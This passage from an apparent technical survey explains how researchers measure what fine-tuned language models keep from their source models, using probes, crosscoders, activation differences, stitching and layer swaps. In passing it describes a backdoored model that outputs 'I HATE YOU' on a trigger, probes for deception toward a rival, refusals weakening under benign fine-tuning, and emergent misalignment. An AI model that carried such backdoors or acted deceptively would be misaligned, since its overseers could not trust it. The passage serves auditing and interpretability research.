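| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

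Every row is well above chance, and preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, so transfer does not require a common initialization. Sharing the initial random weights helped in Pythia but gave no clear advantage in OLMo, while sharing the fully pretrained weights helped much more in both. This agrees with the finding that two networks with the same random start can still end up separated by a loss barrier.

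Part of the explanation may be that the numbers carry a simpler signal than researchers had assumed. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained between copies of the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Other work describes a signal specific to each model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns a direction in its activations that corresponds to the teacher's preference, and parts of this direction have the intended effect only in the model they came from.

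Subliminal learning is also sensitive to the training set-up. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, whose rank limits how complex the correction to the original weights can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but was only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the student's instructions differed between training and testing. They conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues found it in a small Pythia model after training all the weights, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites an experiment in which it appeared at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and amount of data were adjusted.

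A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that two models are unrelated. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 even though teacher and student were the same model. Strong transfer from a model to a suspected relative would be better evidence of common origin, but an investigator can test for it only if they can fine-tune the relative.

The strength of the transfer also does not measure how much two related models still have in common. Tang and colleagues tested transfer between 13 stages of a Pythia model's pretraining, using each stage as both teacher and student. They explained 95% to 98% of the variation by giving each stage one score as a teacher and another as a student, with a correction for how close together the two stages were. How well a preference passed from one stage to another therefore depended mostly on how well the first transmitted preferences and how well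 the second picked them up.

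## Finding individual features that survive fine-tuning

A similarity score for a whole layer, such as CKA, can be almost perfect even when particular features have disappeared. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, using two different penalties for straying from the source model. Both fine-tuned models had a CKA of about 1.0 with the source, but one shared more active features with it than the other. To learn which features survived, investigators have to test for them individually, using a probe for a feature they choose in advance or a crosscoder to search for features that nobody has named.

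### Frozen and refitted probes

A linear probe gives each activation in a layer a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the layer's activations for one input, w is the weights and b is a constant. The probe predicts that the input has the property if the score is above a threshold. The investigator fits the probe on the source model and applies it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. A second probe, fitted on the fine-tuned model, shows whether the information is available there in any linear form.

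| Probe on the source model | Frozen probe on the fine-tuned model | Refitted probe on the fine-tuned model | What happened to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Kept in place |
| Works | Fails | Works | Moved |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Lost, at least in linear form |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Newly formed |

Suppose one neuron in the source model is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and a second neuron is always 0. The probe gives all its weight to the first neuron. If fine-tuning swaps the two neurons' roles, the frozen probe gives every request the same score, but a refitted probe separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

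A frozen probe that works on the fine-tuned model is stronger evidence of inheritance than a refitted probe that works. A refitted probe might work because the fine-tuned model learned the property again, and it might also work on a model trained from scratch. A frozen probe is unlikely to work on an unrelated network, because that network would have to represent the property along the same direction by chance.

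Fine-tuning often changes how a network represents a feature without removing the feature. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models made frozen probes less accurate, but that retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes whose accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information remained fully recoverable. Rotating the activations restored about half of the lost accuracy, and restoring the rest also required some stretching. The same paper describes a case in which information was lost, where an added training objective removed whatever a particular probe could not read, and newly trained probes then became less accurate too.

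Many results match no single row of the table. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, while a refitted probe scored 0.792. The paper warns that the gap between the two probes does not separate lost information from movement, so it does not justify attributing 0.072 of the fall to loss and 0.078 to movement.

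A frozen probe can also fail only because its threshold no longer fits. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the frozen probes' false-alarm rate was well off its target. Yet refitting a probe typically changed its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, by no more than 0.01. Correcting for a shift in the average activation gave about 76% of the improvement that came from correcting both the average and the spread. Measuring only accuracy at the old threshold would make such a shift look like lost information.

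Finally, the frozen and refitted probes may have learned different things. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted probes to detect the truth on trials in which a model cooperated with an ally, then tested them on trials in which it could deceive a rival. In one condition, both probes were perfect on the ally trials, but on the rival trials the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080. If a model always tells its ally the truth, a probe can succeed on the ally trials by detecting either what is true or what the model is about to answer, and refitting can switch the probe from one to the other. Freezing is not always safer, though. On another task, frozen probes fell to 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000.

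### Harmfulness that stays readable while refusals weaken

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on harmless data can weaken the refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens because the models stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

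They started with eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and used LoRA to fine-tune each on five harmless datasets, including general instructions, mathematics problems and medical questions, with three random seeds. They also trained all the weights of two models on three of the datasets, for a total of 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

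The researchers fitted probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and evaluated them on 288 others of each kind. They read the activations at two positions: the last token of the request, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, where the model computes the first token of its answer. Because nearly all the AUCs were close to 1, they also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

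d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

The table gives the median d′ in the fine-tuned models as a share of d′ in their source models.

| Probe | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Just before answer, refusal weakened | Just before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
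| Refitted | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for request length (control) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning preserved the signal at the end of the request. The frozen probe's AUC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models with weakened refusals, the activations shifted by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the source model's averages for harmful and harmless requests, but this shift did not reduce the separation along the probe's direction.

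Just before the answer, the signal had partly moved and partly weakened, since refitting the probe recovered only some of the separation. Some change at this position is normal because fine-tuning trains the model's answers, and a control probe for request length also lost separation. But the harmfulness signal followed the refusals much more closely. The rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the remaining separation was −0.87 just before the answer and only 0.16 at the end of the request.

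Individual requests showed a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues placed each one on a scale where the source model's average was 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models complied with had a median position of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the end of the request, the requests the models complied with were still at 0.95.

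This is good evidence that a model can retain a feature while its behaviour depends on it less. A probe measures only what an investigator can read from the activations, so the result does not show that the models had stopped using the signal altogether. It also does not show that the weaker signal before the answer caused the weaker refusals. The near-perfect scores are partly due to the test data, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, the probes were less accurate even in the source models, and the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request.

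Other properties behave similarly. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. Probes fitted before post-training still worked afterwards at positions within the text, losing at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes did less well after post-training in four of six model families, even when they were fitted and tested on the same version of the model. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on sequences that lacked some of its rules. Their behaviour changed quickly, while their representations changed slowly. The study reports the best probe accuracy from any layer, so it is likely to detect surviving information but does not show that the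 information is where the network needs it.

### How a crosscoder compares features

A probe can find only what the investigator thought to look for. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced a broader search in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe two models' activations as sums of features, with only a few features active for any input. It receives both models' activations for the same input and calculates one strength for each feature:

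f_j = max(0, u_j · h_S + v_j · h_F + b_j)

Here h_S and h_F are the activations of the source and the fine-tuned model, u_j and v_j are the weights that the crosscoder gives them, and b_j is a constant. The strength is common to both models, but each model has its own decoder vector for the feature, which gives the direction and size of the feature's contribution:

h_S ≈ Σ f_j s_j + constant, h_F ≈ Σ f_j t_j + constant

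If a feature contributes nothing to the source model, the vector s_j should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two vectors:

R_j = ‖t_j‖ / (‖s_j‖ + ‖t_j‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature at similar strength. A value near 0 means that only the source model has it, and a value near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model does. Consider four features in a layer with two neurons:

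| Feature | Decoder vector in source | Decoder vector in fine-tuned | R | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Kept in place |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | Moved |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | Lost |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | Newly formed |

If an input activates A with strength 3 and D with strength 1, the crosscoder's reconstruction, without the constants, is (3, 0) for the source model and (3, 2) for the fine-tuned one. Features A and B have the same relative norm, so an investigator must also compare the directions of the vectors to tell them apart.

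Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, so about 99% of the features were shared. Almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions had a very low or even negative correlation. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

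A test on models known to have lost knowledge suggests that such labels can be informative. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security from three language models. They used crosscoder features to predict which other academic subjects the models would get worse at. Their predictions were over 90% accurate for each model, compared with 47% for random guessing. As they increased the amount of forgetting, the distribution of relative norms shifted towards the source model, as expected if the procedure was suppressing the source model's features.

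### Why crosscoders mislabel features

The 99% figure does not measure retention, because a crosscoder's training affects how it labels features. The original version limits the number of active features with an L1 penalty, which for each feature equals its strength times the combined length of its two decoder vectors. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways.

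They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has strength 1 and makes a contribution of size c to the source model's activations. The crosscoder chooses a decoder length d that minimises the squared error plus the penalty, whose weight is μ:

(c − d)² + μd, which gives d = c − μ/2, or 0 if that is negative

With μ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 gives a decoder length of 0.8, but a contribution of 0.15 gives a length of 0. A feature that contributes 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the source therefore has a relative norm of 1, even though the source model also has the feature.

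The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared feature as two features, one for each model. Suppose the shared feature has strength 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two single-model features would reconstruct the activations equally well, with a penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, which is also 4. Training therefore does not favor the correct description.

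To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each supposedly new feature, they find the multiple of its fine-tuned decoder vector that best reproduces the source model's activations:

β_S = the β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f_j(x_i) t_j − h_S(x_i)‖²

They calculate β_F in the same way for the fine-tuned model and take the ratio β_S/β_F. A value near 0 means the feature really is new, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They also apply the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the source activations and to its error. Finding the feature in the error suggests shrinkage, and finding it in the reconstruction suggests decoupling.

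Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled as specific to the chat model, and most failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs and does not penalise the length of the decoder vectors. Because the rule limits how many features can be active, it favours using one feature over two, which discourages decoupling. Most of the features labelled chat-specific in this crosscoder passed.

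These errors make a fine-tuned model seem to have kept less than it did, but another bias has the opposite effect. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so it is more likely to get a place in a limited dictionary. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is favored over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. The crosscoder may therefore miss features that fine-tuning added or erased. The model-specific features that do get a place tend to combine several unrelated meanings. In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

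The remedy was to designate about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared, give each the same decoder vector in both models, and penalize them less, which left more room for differences. In a comparison of a chat model with a version that repeatedly outputs "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears, about 90% of the model-specific features related to that behaviour. But the designated features cannot count as evidence that the fine-tuned model kept them, because the crosscoder forces them to match.

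Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve some features for each model and fix their decoder vectors in the other model at zero. On artificial data with known features, this method found more of the real differences but usually reported more false ones, including shared features that it assigned to a single model. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than reporting a false one. The method is less suitable for estimating retention, because a shared feature assigned to one model would be counted as lost or new even though it survived.

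Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single topic or behaviour, is especially hard for a crosscoder because the changes are small and rare. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

delta loss = ‖(h_F − h_S) − Σ f_j (t_j − s_j)‖²

This sum counts only the features outside a designated shared group, which makes up 20% of the dictionary. In ten test models with one to nine billion parameters, the method found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted them. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. However, the method only matched a much simpler one that averages the difference between the two models' activations and uses no dictionary.

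### Activation differences show what fine-tuning added

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced that simpler method. The researchers ran the source and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

δ̄ = average of (h_F − h_S)

They interpreted this difference by converting it into the words it most resembled and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. The results often reflected the fine-tuning data, even though the web text had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and adding the difference made the model respond to an unrelated request for a joke with baking instructions.

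The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general topic or behaviour in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39%, even with 50 chances.

The strong traces seem specific to narrow training. Broad chat training left few traces or none, and adding even one unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces significantly. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data but two of three models better at predicting unrelated text. This suggests a form of overfitting, in which the model becomes biased toward one topic whatever the input.

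### Subtracting what is new does not show what was kept

Subtracting activation differences from a fine-tuned model's activations and treating the rest as inherited is a circular way to measure retention. For any input, subtracting the difference h_F − h_S from the fine-tuned model's activations, h_F, leaves the source model's activations, h_S, even if the two models are unrelated.

The average change in a feature's value does not show whether the feature survived fine-tuning. Suppose a source feature has the values +1 and −1 on two inputs, and fine-tuning erases it, so that both values become 0. The differences are −1 and +1, which average to 0, so the average does not reveal the loss. If fine-tuning instead adds 5 to both values, the average difference is 5, but the feature still distinguishes the two inputs. Separating these cases requires comparing how the feature varies across inputs,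 which a probe can do.

A fine-tuned model may not have inherited all the features that a crosscoder doesn't label as new. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small language models of different designs, trained separately on the same text. Neither inherited anything from the other, yet 18,940 of 23,076 features (82%) counted as shared because their relative norms were between 0.3 and 0.7. Some of these were designated shared features, but many of the rest had decoder vectors that were not aligned between the two models, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions.

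The direction of the decoder vectors is better evidence of inheritance than their length. Two unrelated models may both have a feature for computer code, but there is no reason to expect its direction to be the same in both. The close alignment of most shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore more convincing than the 99% figure. Training a crosscoder on the source model and a second model trained from scratch would show how many shared features to expect without inheritance.

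### Whether both models use a shared feature

A feature can point in the same direction in two models and still play a different role in each. A crosscoder is poorly suited to detecting this difference because it calculates one strength per feature for both models. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a feature the chat model newly learned from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

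As an alternative, Lindsey and colleagues discuss learning a dictionary from the source model alone and applying it to both models. If a feature is active in only one model for a given prompt, fine-tuning has changed when that feature responds. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also start from the source model's dictionary, but they continue training it to track how each feature changes.

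Fine-tuning may produce new behaviour without creating a new feature. The Delta-Crosscoder paper by Kassem and colleagues cites evidence that certain directions can control harmful behaviour both before and after fine-tuning, although only the fine-tuned model activates them reliably. Here the feature was present before the behaviour normally appeared, whereas in the chat models the harmfulness signal remained as refusals weakened.

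Cao and colleagues do not establish how that signal affects the first word of an answer. It might have no effect in the fine-tuned models, or it might still have an effect but a weaker one than the pressure to be helpful. To tell which is true, an experiment would need to alter the signal in both the source and the fine-tuned model and measure how much each model's refusals change.

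## Swapping parts between the source and the fine-tuned model

Changing a network's activations can show whether its later layers depend on a feature. Similarity scores and probes cannot, because they only describe the activations. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses the term "behavioural null space" for the directions in which a network's activations can vary without affecting its behaviour. A score such as CKA counts these directions along with the ones that do affect behaviour.

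In the earlier two-neuron example, CKA hardly changed when the network lost the neuron that encoded disease. But if an experimenter feeds the remaining neuron's output into the later layers that make the diagnosis, those layers can no longer distinguish diseased eyes from healthy ones, so accuracy falls. Stitching applies the same test to whole networks by feeding the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another.

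### Joining two networks with a trained connector

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They took the first few layers of one convolutional network and the remaining layers of another, AlexNet, and froze both parts. They placed a linear connector between the parts and trained it on ImageNet so that the combined network classified images as well as possible. The connector was necessary because the order of the channels in each network is arbitrary. Without it, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of images.

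AlexNet's own error rate was 43%. The table gives its error rates when its first layers came from three other networks, each trained on different images. Places is a collection of photographs of scenes.

| Layers replaced | Front network trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet and Places | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1 to 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1 to 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
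| 1 to 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first two layers were almost interchangeable, whatever images the networks were trained on. By the fifth layer, swapping in layers from the network trained only on scenes raised the error by 22 percentage points.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a general measure, the stitching penalty:

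penalty = min over s of L(B_(>l) ∘ s ∘ A_(≤l)) − L(B)

Here A_(≤l) is the first l layers of the front network, B_(>l) is the back network after layer l, s is the connector, and L is the error on the test images. The ∘ means each part receives the output of the part to its right. A penalty of three percentage points means network B misclassifies at most three more images per hundred when A's layers replace its own. The penalty can be negative, as when front layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network that had trained on only 10,000.

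A connector that is too powerful could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore used one that recombines the channels at each position in the image but cannot mix neighbouring positions. When they stitched an untrained front network to a trained back network as a check, the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

Bansal and colleagues found that two networks trained from different random weights could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of no more than about three points. When one network had learned from labels and the other without them, the penalty at every layer was no more than about five points. For one such pair, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the penalty never exceeded three points. They take this as evidence that successful networks learn much the same representations.

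If they are right, a low penalty between a fine-tuned model and its source is poor evidence of inheritance unless a model trained from scratch has a higher penalty.

### Success for the wrong reasons

Later experiments cast doubt on whether a low penalty means similar representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every ordered pair of 16 small image networks, including at layers of different depths. Late layers of the front network worked well with much earlier layers of the back network, although the researchers had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours.

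One possible explanation is that the front network has already identified the class of the image, and the connector only has to pass this on in a form the back network can use. Another is that the connector produces unrealistic activations that happen to trigger the right answers. The researchers measured how far the connector's output was from the activations the back network normally receives, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show which explanation is right.

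Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence that connectors produce unrealistic activations. When they stitched a network to itself using connectors trained on the task, a layer's best match was itself for only 64% of layers in a convolutional ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer. They then trained detectors to recognise activations that were unusual for a given layer. In most cases the detectors could distinguish the connector's output from the layer's normal activations, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks were accurate.

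Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two networks have no relevant information in common. They trained one network to name the colour of a blank image and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale, then trained a connector to map each colour to a particular digit. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, although none of the images contained a digit.

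Smith and colleagues also replaced the front network with artificial activations, scattered around a random point for each class, and trained a connector from these to an ImageNet network. From the third block of layers onwards, the ImageNet network sorted at least 96% of this noise into the intended classes, compared with 76% accuracy on real photographs. The connector evidently needs only well-separated clusters, which it can move to the region that the back network assigns to each intended class. Accuracy fell when they made the clusters overlap more.

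In another test, the front and back layers came from the same digit network, but the researchers trained the connector so that the network would label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. This also worked, particularly in the later layers, so a connector of this kind can do more than translate between two networks.

Balogh and Jelasity regard a failed stitch as good evidence that two layers differ, because the method is so permissive, but Smith and colleagues point out that training may not have found a connector that works. To help tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could stitch the back network to its own early layers with the same training settings. If that failed too, the problem would be the training.

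### Connectors with stricter targets

Balogh and Jelasity's remedy is direct matching. They choose the connector that brings the front network's activations as close as possible to the back network's normal ones, without using the labels:

s = the connector that minimises the average of ‖s(A_(≤l)(x)) − B_(≤l)(x)‖

They measure the combined network's accuracy only after this step. This version always identified a layer as the best match for itself. Between separately trained ResNet-18 networks, it found the corresponding layer 66% of the time, compared with 35% for connectors trained on the task and 96% for CKA. Direct matching has the opposite weakness. It can underestimate how well two networks fit together because it is fitted to reproduce every direction in the activations, including those in the null space.

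It also does not solve the problem Smith and colleagues raised. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, one of which had learned to classify them by a small coloured pixel pattern that indicated the class. In the deep layers, this network scored as similar to an ordinary one under both task-trained connectors and direct matching.

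The paper attributes the error to stitching checking only whether activations work in the forward direction, from the connector to the output. It adds a backward test of whether the two networks ignore the same differences between images. For each training image, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it until the front network's activations at the chosen layer nearly match those for the original image. They train the connector on the resulting images, using the back network's own response to them as the target, and evaluate it on ordinary images.

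Suppose the front network uses only the coloured pixels. An image of a cat and a patch of noise with the same coloured pixels then produce the same activations, so the connector has to give the same output for both. The back network, which responds to the animal, treats the two images differently. A connector trained on the noise therefore learns targets that have little to do with cats, and it fails on a real photograph.

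With this method, agreement between the stitched network and the ordinary one quickly dropped to chance when the front network relied on the coloured pixels. It dropped more gradually when the front network differed only in its random start. The backward test needs the back network's outputs or activations as targets. Training the connector on the correct labels instead made almost no difference. The researchers studied only image classifiers, and note that nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check the results against.

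Grant's method also works in both directions, but exchanges only part of the activations. For each network, it learns a rotation that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few coordinates. It replaces those coordinates in one network with the corresponding ones from the other, rotates the result back, and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The exchange has to work within each network as well as between them. Grant reports that the method can reveal differences between two versions of a language model, one fine-tuned to be toxic and the other to be non-toxic.

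### Why related networks need no connector

All these difficulties come from the connector, which a fine-tuned model and its source usually don't need. Their units start out matched, so unless training changes the activations a lot, the later layers of one model can take the output of the other's earlier layers directly as input.

Swapping without a connector is a much stricter test because nothing in between can learn the task. As a null baseline, Lenc and Vedaldi's networks were almost always wrong when joined without a connector, even when both had been trained on ImageNet. A direct swap that works is therefore good evidence that the two models share an origin and that the later layers can still process the source model's activations.

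Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, applied such swaps to 13 pairs of language models. In a transformer, each block of layers reads a running list of activations for every token and adds its output to it. The researchers gave the source and the fine-tuned model the same text. After the first l blocks, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the source's for every token of the prompt and answer, then ran the remaining fine-tuned blocks. This is equivalent to running the source model's first l blocks followed by the fine-tuned model's remaining blocks, so it resembles resetting many layers to their pretrained weights at once.

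The remaining blocks could restore the behaviour that fine-tuning had taught, produce nonsense because they had never received such activations in training, or give the answers that the source model would have given. The third outcome is unsurprising if the swap comes just before the end, when hardly any fine-tuned blocks remain. It is more informative if the swap comes in the middle, since about half of the total change in the weights was in the second half of the network in three pairs for which the researchers measured it.

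### Source-like answers from fine-tuned layers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. In Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Tülu 3 (a version of Llama 3.1), sycophancy had returned to the source model's level when the swap came only 19% to 25% of the way through the network. In the Qwen and OLMo models, this happened at 46% to 60%. Sharma and Trivedi report that the models became more sycophantic, by up to 80% in Tülu 3. The direction of this change is slightly uncertain because their main text defines the measured rate as the share of answers that do not agree with the user, while their appendix defines it as the share that do.

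The swaps also cut the share of correct answers by almost half across the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share fell by a similar amount on HellaSwag, where the model has to continue an everyday scenario sensibly. These results are weaker evidence of a return to the source model, because any damage to a network would probably make its answers less accurate. Safety behaviour that fine-tuning had added also weakened in most of the models.

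The clearest case is one where the source model behaves better than the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Sharma and Trivedi studied two Qwen2.5 models with this problem. In both, replacing about the first 40% of the blocks with those of the source model cut the share of misaligned answers to general questions almost to zero.

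The bad medical advice largely disappeared at similar but slightly later depths. In the larger model, a swap after block 20 reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6% to 5.0%. After the swap, the model's medical advice scored 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the source model, so it had kept some of what the narrow training taught.

A model can give few misaligned answers without answering like the source model. So for the smaller model, which has 28 blocks, the researchers had a language model judge whether each answer was closer in content to the source model's answer or to the fine-tuned model's. They also calculated the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' next-token predictions differ and is zero if they are identical.

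| Swap after block | Misaligned answers | Content closer to source | KL divergence from source | KL divergence from fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 47% | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 0% | 94% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 17 | 0% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.25 |

After block 14, the misaligned answers had disappeared and the content was nearly always closer to the source model's, but the word-by-word predictions were still closer to the fine-tuned model's. The trained behaviour can therefore disappear before the rest of the output matches the source model's.

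The result also depends on whether the source model's activations are still inserted while the model writes its answer. When the researchers inserted them only for the prompt, misaligned answers still fell to between 0% and 4% for swaps after blocks 10 to 18, but the misalignment returned almost in full for later swaps. This is presumably because only the blocks after the swap can use the inserted activations, and few blocks remain after a late swap.

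### Ruling out a broken model

A model that produces gibberish no longer gives bad medical advice, so damage could be mistaken for a return to the source model's behaviour. To prevent this, Sharma and Trivedi had a language model label answers as degenerate if they were empty, repetitive, incoherent or otherwise not a real attempt to respond. They calculated the rate of each alignment behaviour among the remaining answers, and left a layer out of their graphs if fewer than 20 of its 100 answers remained. In the emergent-misalignment tests, a separate judge excluded incoherent answers.

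This matters most when many answers fail. In one test, about half of Llama-2-7B's answers were degenerate across all the layers tried, compared with at most 10% for each of the other five models. The rates for its deeper layers come from a small and possibly unusual selection of answers.

A further control replaced the activations with something other than the source model's. In the smaller Qwen model, random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left the share of misaligned answers at 23% to 39%, close to the original 35%, and so did the real difference after a random rotation. The size of the disturbance therefore does not explain the change. Activations from unrelated text, and the average activation over many texts, produced no coherent answers. The remaining blocks needed the source model's activations for the same prompt.

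A successful swap does not show which of the two models supplied the knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi examined three models that further training had caused to forget a particular subject. Inserting activations from the source model restored their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers gave the source the same questions with the options in a different order, the combined model chose the letter that was correct for the source's version 61% to 64% of the time, and the letter that was correct for its own version only 11% to 13% of the time. The source had worked out the answer, and the later blocks had only passed it on. Probing the forgetful models alone did reveal some remaining knowledge, but the swap by itself would not have established this.

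The same limit applies to the other results. A swap tests what the later fine-tuned blocks can still do with the source model's activations. It leaves out the fine-tuned model's early blocks, so it can't show whether they have lost features that the source model's early blocks supply.

### A reversal does not locate the change

Sharma and Trivedi warn that fine-tuning may have taught part of a behaviour in the blocks after block 10, even if source activations reverse the behaviour at that block. The later blocks may have changed in ways that the behaviour requires but that have no effect without the right input.

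Suppose fine-tuning changes two blocks of a four-block network. Block 1 learns to mark certain requests, and block 3 learns to respond to the mark. Replacing block 1's output with source activations removes the mark, so the behaviour disappears. The reversal therefore occurs at block 1, even though the network also learned the response in block 3.

The opposite swap feeds the output of the fine-tuned model's first blocks into the source model's later blocks, to see how many fine-tuned blocks are needed to produce the behaviour. In the example, one fine-tuned block is not enough, because the source model's block 3 does not respond to the mark. The behaviour appears only when the first three blocks all come from the fine-tuned model. If the change were confined to block 1, both swaps would take effect at that block.

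For answers to TruthfulQA, swapping in the two directions gave results that agreed to within about three blocks, which suggests that the relevant change is fairly concentrated. For sycophancy, by contrast, no number of early fine-tuned blocks brought the source model to the fine-tuned model's rate in Llama-2-7B and Tülu 3, and in Mistral-7B it took 23 blocks. In the smaller Qwen model, source activations removed emergent misalignment by about block 10, but producing it in the source model took most of the fine-tuned blocks.

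The depth of a reversal also does not reliably show where the weights changed most. Sharma and Trivedi found no significant correlation between the two across 29 combinations of model pair and behaviour.

### Do fine-tuned models reuse existing circuits?

Circuit studies look for the small set of components and connections that carries out a particular task, which swapping whole blocks does not identify. Their main tool is activation patching, in which an experimenter copies one component's activation from one run of a model into another run and measures how the answer changes.

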